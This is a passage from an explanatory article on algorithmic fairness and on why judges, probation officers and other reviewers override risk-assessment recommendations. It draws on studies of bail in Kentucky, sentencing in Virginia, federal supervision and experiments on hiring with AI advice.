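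Suppose a more lenient reviewer released one more high scorer in every fifty. This would free 10 more people from A and 4 more from B, and half of those added from each group would fail. The example therefore satisfies the definition, even though 20% of all the people released from A fail, compared with 13% from B. These averages differ because high scorers make up a quarter of the people released from A but only 8% of those released from B. Average outcomes can mislead because they reflect all cases, while a double standard shows only in the borderline ones. This problem is called *infra-marginality*.

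An auditor who relied on the averages would conclude that reviewers were too lenient to A, even though A seemed mistreated when the auditor measured error rates. Equal outcomes in borderline cases also don't rule out discrimination. Arnold and colleagues point out that comparing these outcomes can detect prejudice and inaccurate stereotypes but misses accurate statistical discrimination.

### No causal effect of group membership

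The last definition concerns what would happen if a person belonged to the other group and the consequences of that change followed. Write *D*(A) and *D*(B) for the decisions the person would receive in each case. The strict version requires *D*(A) = *D*(B) for every individual, and a weaker one requires it on average:

Pr(*D*(A) = 0) = Pr(*D*(B) = 0)

In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua defend causal definitions of fairness because courts usually ask the "but-for" question of whether a person would have had a different outcome but for the protected characteristic. Causal methods can also split the total effect of group membership into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other facts, such as education or an arrest record.

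In the example, group membership has no direct effect on the reviewers' decisions, because they look only at the score. It may have an indirect effect if, for example, police patrol A's neighbourhoods more heavily and the resulting arrests raise A's scores. Neither the numbers alone nor a decision log can show whether such an indirect effect exists.

The main objection is that nobody can change a person's race and watch what happens. Mitchell and colleagues mention that researchers can instead run a narrower test by changing only the name on a résumé. Arnold and colleagues consider such experiments infeasible for bail, where judges decide face to face and the stakes are high.

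Binkyte and colleagues add a second test of whether the decision would have been different without the algorithm. They compare the total effect of the protected characteristic on past human decisions with its effect on the algorithm's predictions. An auditor could compare recommendations with final decisions in the same way to find out whether overrides strengthened or weakened the characteristic's effect.

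### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main doctrines of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* concerns intent, and for public officials it rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The fairness definitions closest to it are equal treatment at equal score and the absence of a direct causal effect. Jung and colleagues note that a successful constitutional claim typically needs evidence beyond statistics, such as a document that reveals the motive.

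*Disparate impact* is unjustified harm to a protected group, whatever the intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The company applied the rule equally to everyone, but the Supreme Court held it unlawful because a diploma had little to do with doing the job. Similarly, a reviewer who follows an irrelevant score equally for both groups can cause disparate impact if the score disadvantages one of them.

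Equal treatment at equal true risk is therefore the closest match to disparate impact. Arnold and colleagues argue that their measure fits the doctrine but caution that finding such a gap is probably necessary and perhaps not sufficient to win a case. As they described the law in 2021, the doctrine applied to employment and housing through specific statutes, and to courts that received federal money. Only federal authorities could enforce it against those courts, so a defendant could not sue under it. Neither doctrine prohibits a difference in detention rates by itself.

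### Why no reviewer can satisfy every definition

Chouldechova showed that four quantities constrain one another. Let *p* be a group's base rate and *V* the share of detained people who would have failed. Let *F* be the share of harmless people whom reviewers detain, and *M* the share of people who would fail whom reviewers release. Then

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*)

For group A this is 0.43 × 1.22 × 0.60, or 31%, and for group B it is 0.22 × 1.82 × 0.43, or 17%. If base rates differ and *V* is the same for both groups, the two error rates can't both be equal across groups unless reviewers never detain a harmless person, which makes *F* zero in both groups.

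Chouldechova wrote the formula for risk tools, using a high-risk label instead of detention. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica criticised the tool for its unequal error rates, and its developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk labels were about equally accurate for both groups. Both were right. Because the groups reoffended at different rates, only a perfect tool could have met both standards.

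The formula is arithmetic on a table of decisions and outcomes, so it holds whether a model, a judge or a judge overriding a model made the decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: a score means the same chance of failing in each group, people who would fail have the same average score in each group, and people who would not fail have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of those cases. They note that the result applies equally to human decision makers.

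The reviewers in the example could use overrides to equalise the error rates by detaining half of A's high scorers and none of its low scorers, along with 66% of B's high scorers and 11% of its low scorers. In both groups, 18% of the people who would not fail would then be detained, and 58% of those who would fail would be released. But 89 low scorers from B would be detained and none from A. Half of the people detained from A would have failed if released, compared with about a third of those detained from B.

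Private information can reduce these conflicts by improving prediction in both groups, but it removes them only if it makes prediction perfect. Corbett-Davies and Goel think the impossibility results matter less than people suppose, because they regard most of the conflicting definitions as poor ones. Their argument depends on accepting that true risk is a probability, so it won't persuade someone who thinks a harmless defendant has a claim to equal odds of release.

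### Bias or repair

A reviewer may depart from the score deliberately to correct for an injustice in the data. Suppose failure in the example means a new arrest, and police arrest five of every six people who reoffend in group A but only five of every eight in B. If half of the high scorers in each group are arrested again, then 60% of A's high scorers and 80% of B's reoffend. A reviewer who releases A's high scorers more often is responding to a real difference in risk, but these overrides look like favouritism towards A in the log.

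The correct reading depends on facts outside the log. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes one possible assumption as "what you see is what you get", meaning that the recorded data closely match the qualities that ought to matter. The opposite assumption is that the groups are equal in those qualities and that recorded differences come from how people produced the data. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that, because the true qualities usually can't be measured, reasoning about discrimination in them requires an assumption.

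Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make the best recent case for adjusting predictions for fairness in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that critics who say these adjustments reduce accuracy are measuring it against rearrest, which is distorted by racial disparities in policing, and that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Using the COMPAS data, they found that common prediction models made the racial bias in the records worse, and that adjusting for fairness need not reduce accuracy in predicting violent crime.

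This is a strong reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't establish how large a correction should be. If the true rates are unknown, we can't know that they are equal. The study also adjusted models, which apply the same correction to everyone, whereas reviewers who override for this reason each choose a different amount.

One argument against such overrides is that releasing riskier people from a disadvantaged group can harm that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, so detaining a dangerous defendant mostly benefits the defendant's own community. They acknowledge that arrest records can overstate the risk of minority defendants, especially for minor drug offences, but prefer to predict outcomes that policing distorts less, such as arrests for violence.

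Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues would also make the correction inside the model. If biased teachers write weaker recommendation letters for one racial group, a model that includes race can learn that those students earn better college grades than their letters suggest, and raise their predicted grades. This works because grades provide a separate check on the letters. Arrest data often lack such a check because police activity affects both a person's earlier record and the outcome the model predicts.

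When accurate records reflect injustice, better data won't settle the dispute over fairness. A person who was denied early jobs because of race may really have less experience. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) argue in *Systemic Discrimination* that a researcher who compares "equally qualified" people must choose what counts as a qualification. An employer who hires this person over a more experienced applicant shows bias if the standard is present productivity, but repairs a wrong if the standard is the ability the person had before the earlier discrimination.

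Bohren and colleagues also tested whether people make such corrections unprompted. They asked hiring managers to rate résumés, some of which had less work experience because of racial discrimination documented in an earlier study. The managers knew about that study and how it had shaped the résumés, but still rated those with distinctively Black names and less experience about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the white comparison résumés. Nearly all of the difference came from the experience rather than the names. Supporters of repair can say that past discrimination carries forward unless somebody deliberately corrects for it, and opponents can reply that individual reviewers are poor at making the correction.

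Public opinion doesn't settle which fairness definition to use, partly because people's judgements depend on what they think caused a gap. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 people rated hypothetical cancer-detection models. When they had no information about differences between two racial groups, they preferred models that were equally accurate for both. When they saw that separate models for each group performed differently, they often rated a joint model as fairer if it kept that difference. Most participants were recruited through university and data science networks, so the general public may judge differently.

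An agency that believes its data understate one group's prospects can write a correction into policy, stating its size and reason, so that an auditor can examine the justification. If a reviewer makes the same correction privately and the log records no reason, the auditor has no direct way to tell it from favouritism.

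## Why reviewers depart from a recommendation

Reviewers may rarely override a prediction in order to correct for unjust data. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 online participants to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and those who saw a risk score often predicted a higher or lower risk than the score. When participants described how they had used the score, none mentioned racial bias in arrests. Most overrides probably have other causes, which can affect one group more than another even when the reviewer means to treat everyone alike.

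### Private information, real and imagined

A reviewer who knows something relevant that the model lacks can improve on its recommendation, but some groups may benefit more than others. Suppose a steady job makes a defendant safe to release, the tool has no employment data, and half of the defendants it scores as high-risk in each group have a steady job. If lawyers mention the job for 80% of these employed defendants in group B but only 40% in group A, the judge releases 40% of the defendants scored high-risk in B and 20% in A. All of these overrides are correct, but they create a gap in release rates because the judge hears about fewer of the jobs in group A.

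Reviewers can also depart from a score by adjusting again for facts it already includes. In the 2019 experiment, each participant read 25 short profiles of defendants and estimated each defendant's risk. Some also saw the estimate of a tool that Green and Chen had trained on court records. The profiles contained the five facts the tool used (age, type of offence, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates), plus race and gender, which it did not use. Participants therefore had almost no information that the tool lacked.

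Participants who saw the score went above it in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. They went below it in 29% of predictions about Black defendants and 37% of those about white defendants. After Green and Chen controlled for the other facts, race had no significant association with these departures. Participants tended to add risk for youth, a violent charge or a long record, even though the tool had already counted all three. Black defendants had longer records on average, so a judge who did the same could truthfully tell an auditor that the defendant's record explained the override.

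The departures mostly made the predictions worse. When a predicted risk above 50% counted as high, the tool wrongly rated 10% of the defendants who stayed out of trouble as high risk. The rate was 15% for participants who saw the tool's score and 18% for those who didn't.

### A different tolerance for risk

A reviewer can accept a score as accurate and still disagree about how much risk justifies detention. Suppose the tool recommends detention at a risk of 40% or higher, but a judge prefers a threshold of 30%. The judge then overrides the tool to detain everyone whose risk falls between the two thresholds. If 20 of every 100 people in group A and 10 of every 100 in group B fall in that range, the gap in detention grows by 10 points, even though the judge applies the same standard to both groups.

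Such disagreements can be large. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum defendants must post to leave jail. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had previously set no money bail in only 32%. The legislature applied it to scores below 14 on the state's 24-point scale, while Albright calculates that a recommendation matched to the judges' existing habits would have covered scores below 4.

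Seeing a score can also change how much risk a reviewer will tolerate. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 online participants. About half considered bail cases and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans. Comparing decisions with and without a score would not have shown whether the score changed participants' estimates of risk or their willingness to accept it, so about a quarter of the participants estimated risk while the others made decisions about the same defendants or applicants. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each person as a measure of what the deciders believed.

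In the bail cases, participants made more accurate predictions when they saw a score, but their chance of detaining a defendant also rose more steeply with perceived risk. Recorded risk is higher on average for Black defendants, so this change increased the racial disparity in detention. The increase was small, at 1.9% compared with a simulation in which the score changed only the risk estimates.

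### Goals the model leaves out

Green and Chen describe bail as a balance between risk and other aims, such as protecting the defendant's liberty, allowing a proper defence and sparing the family hardship. A judge who releases a high-scoring defendant with young children at home may be pursuing an aim that the score doesn't measure. If female defendants care for children more often than male defendants do, such overrides will favour women, and a log without reasons will show only that judges were more lenient to women than the algorithm recommended. Whether judges may pursue these other aims depends on the law, and in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, they are allowed to consider only risk.

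A score can also lead reviewers to give these other aims less weight. Government home loans are partly meant to help low-income applicants who can't get affordable loans from banks. In the loan cases, participants who saw a score became less willing to lend at every level of perceived risk, which reduced aid by 8.3%. They were shown an estimate of the chance of default but no similar measure of the applicant's need. The loan data didn't include demographic information, so the experiment can't show which groups lost most.

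Green and Chen also cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. This may be because judges treated poverty as grounds for mercy until the score drew their attention to reoffending.

### Stereotypes

CCC's workshop report distinguishes statistical from taste-based discrimination. In statistical discrimination, a decision maker uses group membership to make up for missing information about a person. In taste-based discrimination, the decision maker dislikes dealing with a group. A good risk score supplies some of the missing information, so it should reduce statistical discrimination but not taste-based discrimination.

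A field experiment with child protection workers fits that prediction. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that, among children in the lower half of predicted risk, workers without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to send a Black child's case for investigation than another child's. When workers had the score, the rates were similar. The paper suggests that the score led workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low scorers instead of judging the child by what they expected of Black children. Black children were a small share of the sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

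In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, risk scores that were higher than people's unaided estimates influenced predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. They measured a score's influence by comparing predictions from people who saw it with predictions from people who didn't. For example, if people estimate a 30% risk without the score, the score is 40%, and people who see it estimate 36%, its influence is 0.6 because they moved six-tenths of the way to the score. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both.

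Participants were thus more willing to accept a higher risk score for Black defendants, and in this case race remained a significant factor after Green and Chen accounted for the defendant's record. But the difference in predicted risk was small. The higher scores raised average predictions by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and the gap between those averages was not statistically significant when each defendant was counted once.

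Green and Chen ran a second experiment after this one, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They later cited both experiments as evidence that people respond to risk scores with racial bias.

### Fear of blame

A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public anger and lose an election, while nobody can show that a detained person would have been harmless. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that loan officers and health professionals deciding whether to hospitalise a patient are in a similar position. All of them have a reason to be harsh that is unrelated to the evidence in a particular case.

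Albright turned this into a model of bail decisions. A judge who sets money bail may cause a detention, which has some cost to the judge. A judge who doesn't may cause a visible failure, which usually costs the judge much more. The judge sets money bail if

chance of failure × cost of failure > chance of detention × cost of detention

where the chance of failure is for release without money bail, and the chance of detention is the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail.

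Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and a judge considers a failure four times as bad as a detention. The judge then sets money bail whenever the chance of failure is above 12.5%. If the legislature recommends release, the judge can point to the recommendation when a case goes wrong. If the judge therefore considers a failure only twice as bad as a detention, the cutoff rises to 25%. Defendants with a risk between 12.5% and 25% now avoid money bail, although their predicted risk hasn't changed.

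Kentucky's experience helps test this, because judges there could get the predictions before the recommendations existed. Court officers described each case to a judge by phone and could say whether the defendant was low, moderate or high risk. The scoring method stayed the same when the new law took effect. In data on about 131,000 cases, decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The law should have changed nothing if recommendations mattered only because they conveyed predictions.

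The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored before. To estimate how often, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. A low label instead of a moderate one raised the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges were already using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions at the boundary between moderate and high risk by 4.6 to 6.2 points from a base of 16%, which gives the 30–40% increase for borderline cases.

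The effect also appeared where the label could give a judge almost no information. Among people with a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero, the share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

These results fit the blame theory, but Albright had no direct measure of blame. After the law, a judge who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, even if it was only "flight risk", so some judges may have followed it to save effort. Others may have deferred to the legislature. Some anecdotal evidence supports the blame theory. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail committed a killing, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment.

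Whatever the motive, whoever writes the recommendation has considerable power. Moving its cutoff by one point can change decisions about people whose predicted risk stays the same, and this affects groups unequally if more people from one group are near the cutoff. The wording can matter too, because under Albright's theory a recommendation to detain would make leniency riskier for the judge than no recommendation.

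Blame could also depend on the defendant's group. Suppose the judge in the example expects twice as much blame, 8 instead of 4, when a released person from group A fails. The judge's cutoffs are then 6.25% for A and 12.5% for B. If a recommendation halves the blame for both groups, the cutoffs rise to 12.5% and 25%. The judge becomes more lenient to both groups, but the difference between the cutoffs doubles. This may be one reason Kentucky judges disregarded lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants.

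### Distrust and disuse

Reviewers may also override a tool because they have seen it fail. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to tolerate an algorithm's mistakes less than another person's. If a tool is less accurate for one group, reviewers may have good reason to distrust it more for that group. But a judge who remembers that one defendant from group A committed a serious crime after release may distrust the next recommendation to release someone from A, even if the tool is no less accurate for that group.

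People also seem to be poor judges of when a tool deserves their trust. In the 2019 experiment, participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. The same was true of their ratings of its fairness. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do slightly worse.

Professionals may ignore a tool for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Ghosting the Machine* draws on interviews with 15 Pennsylvania judges about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised it. After years of public objections, the state's sentencing commission had cut the tool back so far that it no longer showed judges a score. For people rated low or high risk, it showed "Additional Information", meaning that the judge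 should consider ordering a background report. For everyone else, it showed "NA".

Counties already had their own customs about when to order these reports, and the state had done a poor job of informing judges about the tool. Only 17% of the judges approached for the study agreed to an interview, and they probably knew more about risk assessment than most judges. Where local custom governs the use of a tool, two people with the same record can be treated differently because of where they live, and this creates a disparity between groups if the groups live in different counties.

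### Over-reliance on the model

A reviewer who relies too heavily on a tool overrides it too rarely, so the tool's bias passes into the decisions. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) found that some models reduced the bias in decisions people made with them, while others increased it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied how far people follow a biased model. They gave 528 online participants four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three. Four candidates were qualified and matched on quality, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so participants were effectively deciding which of the four qualified candidates to leave out.

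Without AI advice, or with advice that recommended one white and one non-white candidate, participants showed no significant preference. When the simulated AI recommended only the two white candidates for a high-status job, participants chose both about 90% of the time. When it recommended only the two non-white candidates, they favoured those about as often. When the advice had a milder bias, based on the preferences of real language models, participants reproduced it almost exactly. For high-status jobs, this advice favoured white candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time.

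Participants who said that the advice was unimportant sometimes still followed it. Strongly biased advice changed their choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status ones, but by 49% when it favoured the opposite candidates.

The experiment probably overstates how often a recruiter would follow biased advice. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate, and those with no other reason to prefer one could reasonably use it as a tiebreaker. Each participant also saw at most two sets of biased advice, too few to notice a pattern. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on the advice when they noticed its bias.

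One proposed remedy is to show reviewers how biased a model is. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias. The advice and the charts were artificial, and half of the advice was wrong by design. They measured each participant's difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. The average difference was smallest with the chart, and they concluded that the explanations made decisions fairer.

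However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. Even someone who treats both groups alike will be more accurate for one of them by luck, and the difference tends to be larger with fewer decisions. Average accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The last column of the table shows the average difference that luck alone would produce at that accuracy.

| Condition | Decisions | Reported difference | Difference from luck alone |
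|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| With advice and chart | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Luck could therefore account for the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues had run a simulation beforehand and judged that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but these figures suggest that they could. The chart also had no clear effect on reliance. Participants agreed with the advice 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

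### From paid participants to professionals

Most of these experiments used members of the public recruited online. Green and Chen defend this choice in their 2020 paper, citing research in which judges showed many of the same cognitive and racial biases as laypeople, and financial professionals were even more prone to loss aversion. They also argue that judges in real courts have behaved much like the participants in their earlier experiments.

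Other evidence suggests that professionals rely less on recommendations than lay people do. Participants in the 2019 experiment gave the score more weight than their own judgement, while the Pennsylvania judges mostly ignored their tool. Wilson and colleagues' participants adopted the model's preferences, whereas the hiring and lending staff in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues kept acting on their own preferences. Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience made no significant difference, but few online participants probably screen résumés for a living.

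Online experiments also remove some causes of overrides. Participants can't meet the defendant or hear from a lawyer, and nobody will blame them if a released person commits a crime. In the 2019 experiment, their pay depended partly on accurate predictions. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton likewise asked laypeople to predict re-arrests, which is only part of a judge's decision. Such experiments can't show how often professionals override a score because of useful private information or fear of blame.

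They are probably a better guide to double counting and to the unequal influence of high scores, because both can arise when someone reads a short file and decides quickly, as judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually did.

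## Overrides in bail, sentencing and supervision

Court and probation records lack the controls of an experiment, but they show what professionals did in real cases that affected people's liberty. Researchers have used them to study overrides in Kentucky bail decisions, Virginia sentencing, federal supervision and Georgia parole. The group that received more of the harsh overrides varied by setting.

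### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky was among the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in bail decisions (The Intercept, 2020). Stevenson compared outcomes in more than one million criminal cases before and after the 2011 law that introduced this requirement and the lenient recommendation. Judges changed their bail decisions a good deal, but releases rose only slightly. Dropping money bail doesn't free anyone who would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and new arrests before trial also increased. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, and more than half of the gain had gone by early 2016, according to The Intercept.

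Stevenson found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law. Once she allowed each region its own trend, she found no effect of the law on racial disparities in detention. A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed at the same time. The law was about 150 pages long and, among other things, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which changed who came before a judge.

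Albright excluded those misdemeanours when comparing defendants with and without a recommendation. According to the March 2024 version of the paper, 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants avoided money bail before the law. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the law raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

Part of the resulting gap came from the scores. Black defendants averaged 6.4 on the 24-point scale and white defendants 5.3, so if judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points. If judges had overridden recommendations at equal rates for both groups, the gap would have been smaller than 3.3 points, so they must have overridden the lenient recommendation more often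 for Black defendants.

The gap also appeared among defendants with the same score. Before the law, Black and white defendants with equal scores often had similar chances of avoiding money bail, and at scores of 3 to 5 Black defendants were slightly more likely to avoid it. Afterwards, white defendants were consistently more likely to avoid it at every score that carried the lenient recommendation. Above the cutoff, where there was no recommendation, the two groups' chances remained about equal.

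Albright then examined how much of the 8-point difference in the law's effect arose between judges and how much within each judge's own cases. To remove the differences between judges, Albright estimated a separate level of leniency for each judge before and after the law, and for scores on each side of the cutoff. The 8-point difference shrank by 75%, to about 2 points, so about 6 points came from differences between judges. The remaining 2 points were not statistically significant, but they are an average over all judges, so some judges may still have treated the groups unequally.

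This was possible because in more than half of Kentucky's counties fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Albright looked at the 114 judges with at least 50 decisions both before and after the law, who handled nearly all the cases. For each additional 10 percentage points in a judge's share of Black defendants, the judge's increase in lenient decisions in response to the recommendation was about 4 points smaller. At that rate, a judge with 35% Black defendants would have increased lenient decisions by about 12 points less than a judge with 5%.

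Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less protection from blame in racially mixed places. Judges' experience, contested elections and local crime rates did not explain the pattern, but it lost statistical significance when the analysis also controlled for whether a county was rural. Kentucky's data therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of a county's racial make-up from the effect of being rural.

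Stevenson and Albright agree more than their main results suggest. Stevenson allowed for regional trends, which tests whether the law changed how courts treated their own defendants but also removes the regional differences that produced most of Albright's gap. An auditor who wants to know what happened to Black defendants across the state should leave those differences in.

The first version of Albright's paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, appeared in September 2019. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a commentary in the Kentucky Law Journal, cites it and attributes racial disparities in Kentucky to risk assessment tools. The 2024 analysis supports a narrower claim, that lenient recommendations across the state helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same scores, mostly because responses to them varied from judge to judge. This gap opened without any change in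 how the state calculated scores, so the tool alone can't have caused it.

Albright's 2024 paper had a full section on race, but the outline of the 2025 paper has none. McKay's summary of the September 2024 version doesn't mention race, and neither do the abstract and introduction of the April 2025 version. The newer paper focuses on isolating the effect of the recommendation itself. The omission doesn't mean the race result was retracted, but the evidence for it is the 2024 version.

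Those estimates by race don't separate the effect of recommendations from that of risk levels. If judges with mostly white defendants had ignored the levels more often before 2011, part of their larger response may have come from starting to use the levels. The data from before the law cover less than three months. The race analysis includes 142,089 cases, about 11,000 more than the sample described elsewhere in the paper. The analysis measures money bail, so it doesn't show how many more Black defendants stayed in jail.

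### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined Kentucky and Virginia in a brief that stressed how much a tool's effects depend on how judges use it. For nonviolent felonies, Virginia's tool recommends diversion, an alternative to jail or prison, when the score falls below a cutoff. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges varied widely in their use of the tool.

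Stevenson and Doleac measured its influence by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who had nearly the same risk but a different recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges made harsh overrides in more than half of the cases where diversion was recommended.

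Stevenson and Doleac then compared defendants eligible for the tool with those who weren't, before and after its introduction. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offences did not change, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

Black defendants had substantially higher scores than other defendants, but racial disparities in sentencing did not measurably change statewide. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts where a low-risk label increased leniency most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

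This second result needs more caution than the statewide one. Stevenson and Doleac identified the responsive courts from estimates for individual judges, which rest on far fewer cases, so some courts may be in the group by chance. Sentences also reflect plea agreements, so a difference in sentences between defendants with equal scores may come from prosecutors as well as judges.

The results for age are clearer. Young defendants had much higher scores than older ones because the tool counts youth as a risk factor. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, defendants under 23 became 15 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison and their sentences rose by 53%, both relative to older defendants. The actual increases were 4 percentage points and 12%. Judges' lenient overrides thus prevented about three-quarters of the increases that full compliance would have caused,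 although the age gap was still wider than before the tool was introduced.

The same overrides made the tool less effective. It could reduce crime without raising incarceration only if judges gave less prison time to low-risk people and more to high-risk people, and many of the highest-risk people were young. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for their actions. An auditor who judged these overrides by reoffending alone would count them as errors, even if judges knew the risk and chose to be lenient.

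Stevenson and Doleac considered other reasons why reoffending did not fall. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which is evidence against the possibility that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend and so cancelled out the benefit of confining them. They also built their own prediction model, which, like the official score, explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Both could still sort many defendants by risk, but it's unclear how much this added to what judges already knew.

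### Federal supervision

Federal probation officers use the four risk levels described earlier to decide how closely to supervise people after conviction. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 27,480 of them (10.6%), and all but about 250 of these overrides raised it.

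The paper gives the racial make-up of the people who received each type of override. Dividing by the size of each group gives the override rates below.

| Type of override | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 9.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Policy, other | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Discretionary | 6.3% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Any | 16.3% | 7.6% | 6.2% |

White people were about twice as likely as Black people to receive an override, and nearly all of these were harsh. Sex-offence policy accounts for most of the difference. Officers also used discretionary overrides more often for white people, whereas the rates were almost equal in the 2016 study of the same system.

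Even the discretionary gap doesn't show that officers were harder on white people. Officers can't raise someone who is already at the highest level, and they overrode about 16% of people at the lowest level but almost nobody at the top. A group with lower scores would therefore receive more upward overrides even if officers treated everyone at the same level alike. Cohen and colleagues do not break the levels down by race, so it is unclear whether this explains the gap, or whether overrides widened or narrowed the racial gap in supervision.

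Officers moved 47% of the low-risk people they overrode straight to the highest level. For sex offences, 93% of overrides were to the highest level. The next table shows how often people with overrides were arrested again within two years, grouped by their original level and then by the level the officer chose.

| Level | New arrest, by original level | New arrest, by level after override |
|---|---|---|
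| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% (33 people) | 16.9% |

The original levels sorted people well up to moderate, but there were very few people above that level to compare. The officers' levels sorted them poorly. Cohen and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among people with overrides, the AUC fell from 0.67 with the original levels to 0.56 with the officers' levels. Sex-offence overrides reduced it from 0.66 to 0.51, while discretionary ones reduced it only from 0.67 to 0.63. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a policy that treated nearly everyone convicted of a sex offence as high risk.

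Officers' stated reasons may explain why their discretionary overrides also did badly. Over half cited factors the tool had already counted, such as drug use and criminal history. Another 36% belonged under one of the policy categories. Some overrides reflected workload instead of risk, for example when a court had ordered location monitoring and the officer needed more time for the case.

The study's main weakness is that supervision can affect arrests. Closer supervision may prevent some offences and reveal others. If it prevents offences, someone the officer correctly saw as dangerous would have fewer arrests, and the override would look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because people with overrides had the same overall arrest rate, 15.0%, under the original and the adjusted levels. But the two rates had to match because they cover the same people and outcomes,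 sorted in two ways.

They also matched people who had overrides with people who did not but had similar scores, backgrounds and districts. At the same final level, the odds of a new arrest were about 60% lower for those with overrides. This is expected if officers had placed low scorers among high scorers, but it doesn't show what would have happened under lighter supervision. The outcome is also broad because it includes any new felony or misdemeanour arrest, while the sex-offence policy aimed to prevent rarer, more serious crimes.

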